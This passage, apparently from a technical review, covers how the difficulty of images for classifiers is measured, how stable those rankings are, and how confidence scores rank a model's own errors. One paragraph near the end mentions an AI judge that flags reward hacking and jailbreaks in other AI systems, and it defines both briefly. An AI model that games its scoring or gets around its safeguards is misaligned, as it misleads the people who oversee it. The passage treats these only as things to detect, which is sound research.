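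A network trained on other data can also provide a measure of difficulty. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions. They compute the average CLIP feature vector for each class and for the whole training set, then score an image as

difficulty = d(image, average of its class) − d(image, average of all images)

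Here d is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how widely the features normally vary in each direction. Suppose there is only one feature, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in the class, and an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 in the whole set. An image with a feature value of 5 scores 1² − (5/4)² = −0.56, which makes it easy, while an image with a value of 1 scores 3² − (1/4)² = 8.94, which makes it hard. The paper's printed formulas have the opposite signs, but its description and results match the signs used here.

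The method needs no new training, only one pass of each image through CLIP. On the 500 ImageNet validation images it ranked hardest, a separately trained ResNet-34 got nearly 90% wrong, against about 26% overall. But the score uses the dataset's label, so some of this agreement may come from wrong labels. A clear photograph of a dog labeled "cat" ranks as hard because it lies far from the average cat, and a network that correctly answers "dog" is marked wrong. Cui and colleagues also warn that CLIP is a poor choice for medical images, which differ greatly from its training images.

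### How much rankings change between runs

Most of these measures depend on a training run, and a new run changes the ranking even when the data and the network's design stay the same. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 copies of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and computed eight scores, including average loss and forgetting events. They averaged each score over five runs and compared the ranking with one from another five runs. Depending on the score, the median image moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. The upper end of the 95% interval for these moves was between 10% and 40% of the dataset. When they split the images into an easy half and a hard half, 5% to 20% switched halves. Hard images generally varied more than easy ones.

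Toneva and colleagues' forgetting counts seem much more stable, with an average linear correlation of 0.892 between single runs and 0.976 between two sets of five runs. But even a correlation of 0.976 allows large changes in rank. If two normally distributed scores were correlated that closely, the median change in an image's rank would be about 4% of the dataset's size, which is within the range that Kwok and colleagues found. For WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.75 between single runs, so individual ranks there are probably less reliable.

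The number of runs needed depends on the score and on how precise the ranking must be. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve it. If changes in rank shrink at the same rate, a score whose median change in rank is 3% of the dataset with five runs would need about 45 runs to reach 1%, and one that starts at 10% would need about 500. Five runs are enough to identify clearly easy or clearly hard images, but not to reliably rank two images of similar difficulty.

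Like noise in human judgements, this variation lowers a score's correlation with confidence, even if both measure exactly the same thing.

### Whether one order of difficulty exists

The scores rank examples in broadly the same order. Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over 40 runs and added two published scores based on groups of models and on retraining. Every pair of scores had a Spearman correlation above 0.6, and most were much higher. A single combined dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation across the scores. *When Do Curricula Work?* also found high rank correlations on CIFAR-10 among loss, C-score and the epoch after which a network always gets an example right.

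The 85% figure probably overstates how well independent measures would agree. Loss, accuracy and the gap between class probabilities all come from the same network outputs, so including all of them strengthens their common dimension. Kwok and colleagues also scored only training images, and an image can be easy to fit during training but hard to classify when left out, or the reverse, as Baldock and colleagues show with flying birds and ostriches.

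The order also depends on the network's design. Jiang and colleagues found correlations above 0.91 between C-scores from four convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters. But Kwok and colleagues tested individual images and found that many changed in difficulty between designs by more than run-to-run variation could explain. For most difficulty measures, the scores of eight CIFAR-10 images were enough to tell every VGG-16 network from every ResNet-20. These results are compatible because a correlation over 50,000 images can stay high even when thousands of them change in difficulty. The images most sensitive to a network's design were visibly harder than the least sensitive ones, so the order varies most among hard images, which are the ones people most need to rank.

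Some researchers deal with the differences by combining several measures. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of vision models in scientific fields, rescales learning speed, forgetting events, prediction depth and distance from typical features to between 0 and 1, then averages them. Averaging can cover more kinds of difficulty than any one measure, but it may not make the ranking more stable. When Kwok and colleagues ranked images by the dimension their scores had in common, the ranking varied between runs about as much as one based on a typical single score.

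### How independent the measures are

Agreement between confidence and another measure is stronger evidence when the two have little else in common. The table lists three things they can share.

| Measure | Uses the image's label | Uses networks trained on the same dataset | Uses softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction depth | no | yes | only at the final layer |
| C-score | yes | yes | no |
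| Forgetting events | yes | yes | no |
| Confidence averaged over training | yes | yes | yes |
| Failure across models | yes | usually | no |
| Confusion score | no | yes | yes |
| Distance in CLIP features | yes | no | no |

Several measures can agree that an image is hard only because they all use the same wrong label. If a clear photograph of a frog is labelled "cat", its true-class confidence rises late in training, networks trained without it usually classify it as a frog, and its CLIP features lie far from those of cats. The image is therefore hard by all three measures, although people would recognise the frog at once. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training set, and found that more than 95% of the images in the quarter with the lowest average true-class confidence had random labels. The score is therefore very good at finding label errors, but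 in a dataset with many errors, its ranking will partly reflect wrong labels rather than how hard the images are.

Two scores from the same training run also share that run's random variation. Kwok and colleagues found that closely related scores, such as forgetting events and the epoch of final learning, agreed better when both came from one run than when one came from a single run and the other was averaged over many. Studies that compare confidence with a difficulty score should therefore compute the two from separately trained networks.

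Training networks separately doesn't remove biases that come from the data. If most training photographs with a blue background show planes, every network trained on them may confidently classify a flying bird as a plane. The bird would then look easy by top-class confidence, prediction depth and confusion scores, though people might have no trouble seeing the mistake.

On CIFAR-10, averaged confidence correlates with the C-score at about 0.9, while the C-score's correlation with human judgements was only 0.316 in the comparison by Peng and colleagues. Noise in the human data and the small number of truly ambiguous images explain part of this gap. But a score that closely matches the C-score may only capture what is hard for similar networks trained on the same images. Such a score is useful for choosing training examples or predicting other networks' errors, but much less useful for predicting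 what people will find hard.

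## How well confidence ranks a model's own mistakes

A classifier that can abstain only needs a score that separates the inputs it gets wrong from those it gets right, which is the narrowest standard of difficulty. Most proposed replacements for top-class confidence do no better overall by this standard, although a small change to the logits greatly improves the ranking in some recent image classifiers.

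### Answering only above a threshold

In selective classification, the classifier answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the input on. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. The table lists the points on this curve for ten inputs, sorted by confidence.

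| Coverage | Confidence of the last input accepted | Its answer | Errors so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.98 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.97 | wrong | 1 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.95 | right | 1 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.90 | right | 1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.85 | right | 1 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.75 | right | 1 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.65 | wrong | 2 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.55 | right | 2 | 0.22 |
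| 100% | 0.45 | wrong | 3 | 0.30 |

The area under the curve is the average risk, here 0.187. A perfect ranking would put the three errors last, giving an area of 0.065, and a random ranking would give 0.30 on average. Cattelan and Silva rescale the area so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random, which gives (0.187 − 0.065)/(0.30 − 0.065), or 0.52. This makes classifiers with different error rates easier to compare.

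The area penalises confident mistakes more heavily than error-ranking AUROC does. The AUROC of this example is 15/21, or 0.71. If the model had instead got the sixth, seventh and eighth inputs wrong, the AUROC would stay the same, but the normalised area would fall to 0.35 because the five most confident answers would all be right.

Differences in how well models' confidence ranks their mistakes matter when a user needs a very low error rate. In Cattelan and Silva's study, one large vision transformer reached a 2% error rate on ImageNet by answering only the 61.9% of images with the highest confidence scores. EfficientNet-V2-XL classifies 85.6% of ImageNet images correctly, but its error rate never fell below 5% at any threshold. When it was already answering only a small share of the images, raising the threshold further increased its error rate.

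### Chow's rule

If softmax gave the true class probabilities, top-class confidence would be the best possible score for deciding which predictions to withhold. This is Chow's rule, the old result mentioned earlier. The chance of an error on an input would then be one minus its confidence. Suppose the classifier accepts an input with a 20% chance of error and rejects one with a 10% chance. Swapping them leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.1. If the classifier accepts inputs in order of confidence, no swap can lower it further.

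The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so the scores themselves can be badly calibrated. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raising every true probability to the thousandth power. This changes 0.999 to 0.37 and 0.99 to 0.00004, but the ranking is still optimal.

Even an optimal ranking leaves some errors near the top, because a prediction with a true probability of 0.9 is still wrong one time in ten. Rabanser and Papernot split the gap between a classifier and a perfect selective classifier into several parts. One is ranking error, the share of inputs that would have to be swapped to turn the accepted set into the ideal one. Another is approximation error, which reflects how far the model's probabilities are from the true class probabilities. They argue that a better approximation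 also tends to improve the confidence ranking.

### A contest between confidence scores

Real networks don't meet Chow's condition, so another score could in principle do better. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* with a benchmark called FD-Shifts. They pointed out that separate research communities had been developing scores for catching failures without comparing them.

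The benchmark covers six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. Its classifiers are convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Some test images resemble the training images. Others are corrupted by noise or blur, show new varieties of a known class, or belong to classes absent from the training data. Jaeger and colleagues computed softmax from 64-bit logits, so rounding did not put confidence at a disadvantage.

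No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across this range of failures. One baseline was ordinary top-class confidence. Another averaged the softmax outputs of 50 passes, each with some of the network's units switched off at random, so part of the baselines' success required 50 times as much computation.

Some alternative scores did better than ordinary confidence on individual datasets. On tissue slides like those in training, the area for the convolutional network was 0.0101 with ordinary confidence, 0.0069 with the 50-pass average and 0.0050 with ConfidNet, a second network that Corbière and colleagues trained to estimate true-class confidence. But on wildlife photographs, the area was 0.143 with ConfidNet and 0.062 with ordinary confidence. Someone choosing a score for a new application would not know in advance which result to expect.

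The benchmark also shows that AUROC can rank the wrong system higher. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the 50-pass average, but the networks trained for random switching were more accurate, and the 50-pass average had the slightly smaller area, 0.00523 against 0.00532.

### Where the largest logit does better

The largest logit, taken before softmax, was one of the rivals. The table gives areas multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

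| Test images | Convolutional, confidence | Convolutional, largest logit | Transformer, confidence | Transformer, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70.2 | 87.6 | 14.2 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 312 | 69.0 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar classes | 312 | 318 | 238 | 226 |
| House numbers, familiar | 4.85 | 5.49 | 4.02 | 4.91 |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar classes | 55.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
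| Wildlife, familiar | 62.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 111 |
| Wildlife, with unfamiliar species | 217 | 240 | 267 | 271 |

Confidence did better than the largest logit on all the familiar and corrupted images in the table. The largest logit was often better when the test included unfamiliar classes, though not for the wildlife photographs. The tests with unfamiliar classes count every image from such a class as a failure and leave out familiar images that the classifier got wrong. A score can therefore do well on these tests without being good at finding mistakes on familiar images.

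Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the logits. The largest logit includes it, which can be a disadvantage on familiar images. An input with logits of 10, 9 and 0 has a larger top logit than one with 6, 1 and 0, but its top two logits are closer together. Softmax gives the first input a confidence of 0.73 and the second 0.99, which is the more sensible order if the logits are accurate.

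The size of the logits helps to identify unfamiliar images. Pearce and colleagues explain that a trained network responds mainly to the features that distinguish its own classes, so images without those features tend to produce shorter feature vectors and therefore smaller logits. Shorter feature vectors also lower softmax confidence, which helps to explain why it flags unfamiliar images better than its reputation suggests. In the published tests that Pearce and colleagues collected, its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, and methods designed for the purpose typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. They traced its failures mainly to unfamiliar images whose features overlapped with those of familiar ones, not to confidence that kept rising far from the training data.

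### Normalised logits in 84 classifiers

Cattelan and Silva wanted to know whether scores computed from the logits alone could repair classifiers such as EfficientNet-V2-XL. They took 84 trained ImageNet classifiers, used 5,000 images to tune each score and tested it on another 45,000, repeating this for ten random splits. Their best method subtracts the average logit, divides by a measure of the logits' overall size, and uses the largest result as the score:

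score = (z₁ − z̄) / (Σⱼ |zⱼ − z̄|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here z₁ is the largest logit, z̄ is the average of the logits, and p is chosen on the tuning images and is usually between 4 and 6. The calculation needs no retraining, unlike the logit normalisation that Wei and colleagues apply during training.

When p is high, small logits hardly matter. For example, two inputs might go through a network with 1,000 classes, where the average logit is zero.

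| | Top logit | Runner-up | All other logits | Confidence | Normalised score, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 8 | 7 | about 0 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Input B | 6 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

For input B, no class comes close to the top one, but softmax still gives low confidence because a little probability goes to each of the other 999 classes. Normalisation nearly removes their effect and ranks B first. That is an improvement only if the network has given unlikely classes too much probability. In EfficientNet-B3, one of the classifiers, the classes ranked 100th and below together counted about twice as much as the runner-up in the softmax calculation, but only about 2% as much after normalisation.

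The table compares EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose confidence ranked errors very poorly, with VGG16, an older and less accurate network. It gives the normalised area, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Confidence, temperature tuned for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Confidence, temperature tuned for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
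| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest logit, unnormalised | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Largest logit, normalised | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Normalisation cut the area for EfficientNet-V2-XL by about 62% and raised its AUROC from 0.773 to 0.874. The network could then answer 55.3% of the images with a 2% error rate. VGG16 gained nothing from any of the methods. The unnormalised logit was much worse than confidence for both networks, so avoiding softmax does not by itself explain the improvement from normalisation.

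In EfficientNet-V2-XL, a temperature chosen for ranking cut the area by more than half. This contradicts the common belief, stated in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), that temperature scaling does not change the ranking of confidence scores.

Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved by more than 0.01. Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping ordinary confidence for the other 26, which can be identified using the tuning images. Fewer than 500 of those images were enough for near-optimal results. After tuning, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it did at selective classification, so the earlier poor rankings were not an unavoidable result of high accuracy.

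The gains also carried over to somewhat different images. A ResNet-50 with 80.8% accuracy on ImageNet scored 69.8% on ImageNetV2. By skipping the lowest-scoring images, it could get back to 80.8% while still answering 76.2% of the new images using confidence, or 78.7% using normalised logits.

### Underconfidence as the likelier fault

Cattelan and Silva found that the classifiers that normalisation improved most tended to be underconfident, while those that gave many images a confidence above 0.999 tended to rank their errors well already. This contradicted their expectation that normalisation would work by correcting overconfidence. They had reasoned that unusually large logits would mark the parts of the data where a network had fitted its training examples too closely.

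This pattern comes from comparing networks that also differ in design and training, so it can't establish that high confidence improves the ranking. The temperature experiments are more informative because they change only the scores. The best temperatures for ranking were generally below one. Such temperatures scale up the logits and push every top-class confidence closer to one. In EfficientNet-V2-XL, lowering the temperature therefore crowded the scores nearer to one and improved the ranking.

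Saturation therefore does not generally ruin the ranking of errors, but it can create ties when software rounds the scores, and it can harm methods that depend on the scores' values. For example, *MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) estimates a network's accuracy on a whole unlabelled dataset from the overall size of its normalised outputs. Normalising with softmax worked well on a dataset where the network was well calibrated but failed on one where it was not. Replacing the exponential with the slower-growing 1 + z + z²/2 gave better estimates on the second dataset.

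### Why label smoothing damages the ranking

Cattelan and Silva suspected that training methods such as label smoothing caused the underconfidence. Xia and colleagues tested this by training the same networks with different amounts of smoothing and keeping everything else fixed. Smoothing consistently made selective classification worse, and more smoothing made it worse still, even where smoothing slightly improved overall accuracy. To reach a 1% error rate on ImageNet, all the smoothed networks had to reject almost every image.

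Another test ran a ResNet-50 on 40,000 ImageNet photographs mixed with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. The table shows the errors among the most confident tenth of these images, about 9,090.

| Smoothing | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

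Smoothing lowers the target for every image by the same rule, so one might expect it to lower all the scores without disturbing their order. Xia and colleagues explain the damage by comparing the gradients of the smoothed and ordinary losses. The difference for the top logit is

extra downward push = α × (true probability of the predicted class − 1/K)

where α is the amount of smoothing and K is the number of classes. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 if the prediction has a 95% chance of being right and 0.030 if it has a 30% chance. Smoothing therefore holds down the logits of good predictions more than those of bad ones. In the smoothed ResNet-50, wrong predictions did have larger top logits than right predictions with the same confidence. Without smoothing, there was little difference.

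This also explains why normalisation repairs smoothed networks and hardly affects the others. Xia and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a set of positive logits lowers the normalised score but leaves softmax unchanged. The proof doesn't apply directly to their method, which subtracts the average logit and so removes any such constant, but a close rival has a similar effect. Input A in the earlier example has a confidence of 0.59, a top logit of 8 and a normalised score of 0.92. An input with no close rival would reach the same confidence with a top logit of about 7.3, and its normalised score would be 1.00. Among inputs with equal confidence, normalisation therefore still gives lower scores to those with larger top logits.

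### Prediction sets and saturated scores

Saturation could do more harm in conformal prediction, where a classifier returns a set of possible labels instead of one answer. The method scores how badly each label fits an input. It computes this score for the correct label of each held-out example and finds the threshold that, for instance, 90% of these scores fall below. For a new input, it returns every label whose score is below the threshold. If the new inputs resemble the held-out ones, at least 90% of the sets contain the correct label on average. Ideally, harder inputs get larger sets.

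Akhavan Attar and colleagues argue that saturated softmax scores prevent the sets from adapting in this way. A common score, APS, adds up the class probabilities from the most likely class down to the label being scored. For the two CIFAR-100 images described earlier, with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998, every label below the top one scores between 0.998 and 1. Their sets will therefore usually be about the same size, although the network got only one of the images right.

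Their remedy multiplies each label's score by a weight computed from the logits:

new score = S × (1/β) log(1 + exp(β × negative energy))

Here S is the original score, negative energy is the log of the summed exponentials of the logits, and β controls how sharply the weight bends near zero. When negative energy is large, the weight is almost equal to it. Weighting the score is equivalent to giving each input its own threshold, so halving an input's weight doubles its threshold and usually enlarges its set.

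The table gives average set sizes for APS and for RAPS, a variant that penalises labels far down the ranking. Actual coverage stayed close to the target in every case.

| Images | Target coverage | APS | APS with energy | RAPS | RAPS with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 3.17 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 25.79 | 22.90 | 30.88 | 23.63 |
| ImageNet | 90% | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
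| ImageNet | 99% | 39.08 | 32.93 | 37.01 | 31.47 |
| Places365 | 90% | 7.56 | 7.11 | 7.37 | 6.85 |
| Places365 | 99% | 46.81 | 40.73 | 50.64 | 41.59 |

At 90% coverage, energy made little difference on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At 99%, where the prediction sets must include the correct label even for very hard images, it made them 11% to 23% smaller. It helped more when some classes had fewer training images than others. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, the average APS set at 99% coverage shrank from 45.1 labels to 34.8.

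Akhavan Attar and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-100 network on scene photographs that belonged to none of its classes. With a target of 90%, the average APS set grew from 6.2 to 86.8 of the 100 possible labels, while the average RAPS set grew only from 3.7 to 5.5. The APS sets probably grew so much because APS scores never exceed 1, which means that an input whose threshold rises above 1 gets every label. A set of all 100 labels is a clear warning, but it can't show which unfamiliar images are harder than others.

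The experiments show that energy adds useful information, but they don't establish that saturation was the problem. Energy spreads out the crowded values and also reflects the overall size of the logits, so either effect could explain the smaller sets. Using the margin as the weight would separate these explanations, because the margin contains the same information as top-class confidence without the crowding. If it reduced the sets as much as energy did, saturation would be the likely cause.

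### Combining confidence with other signals

Work from 2026 has mostly tried to supplement confidence rather than replace it. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested a classifier that got 708 of 10,000 images wrong. It compared softmax entropy, which performed almost identically to top-class confidence, with a combination of three signals, including distance from typical features.

| Images accepted | Errors, softmax entropy | Errors, three signals combined |
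|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 111 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 281 | 286 |

Ranking by distance alone put 48 errors among the first 5,000 images. The extra signals worsened the ranking most among the most trusted predictions, where ranking by softmax score gave only one error in 625.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers a reason why distance scores often add so little to confidence. Most of them measure how clearly an input belongs to one class, which confidence already reflects. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUROC of their distance score by 5.6 percentage points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

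CANARY removes the 512 directions in which image features vary most, measures how far the remaining features lie from those of training images in the predicted class, and combines this distance with confidence. It matched or outperformed confidence alone in 382 of 385 combinations of network and altered test set. Many of these gains may be small, since the method can rely almost entirely on confidence, depending on a weight tuned on ordinary images. In two versions of the same transformer, AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, with the larger gain in the version whose confidence ranked errors less well.

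Shin and Kim also argue that confidence inherently misses some information, because it responds to small changes in a feature vector along only one of the vector's 768 directions. The same is true of any smooth score that reduces the features to a single number, including CANARY's combined score. The argument explains how confidence could miss something useful, but experiments are needed to show that it does.

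Confidence can also rank a model's errors above its correct answers when the question put to the model does not match what the labels measure. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a language model that judges whether other AI systems have misbehaved, using a confidence score that depends only on the probabilities of its possible verdicts. The AUROC was 0.878 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and 0.846 for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For social bias it was 0.355, well below chance, and the most confident tenth of verdicts were all wrong. The judge had been given a general question that did not describe what the social-bias labels measured.

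### Pairs that an error ranking never compares

Ranking a model's errors well is a much weaker requirement than matching human judgements of difficulty. Error-ranking AUROC compares only pairs with one right prediction and one wrong one, which make up 13% of the roughly 50 million pairs among the 10,000 images in *ShiftGuard*. A confidence score could therefore reach a perfect AUROC of 1 while putting the 9,292 correctly classified images in random order, whereas its Spearman correlation with human judgements depends on the order of all 10,000.

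VGG16's AUROC of 0.866 is therefore consistent with the correlations of about 0.27 between confidence and human judgements in other networks. Tuning a score to find errors does not necessarily raise those correlations. Akhavan Attar and colleagues also measure difficulty by the model's own performance, using the rank it gives the correct label.

The two goals even conflict for images that people find easy and the network misclassifies, such as the familiar objects at odd angles.
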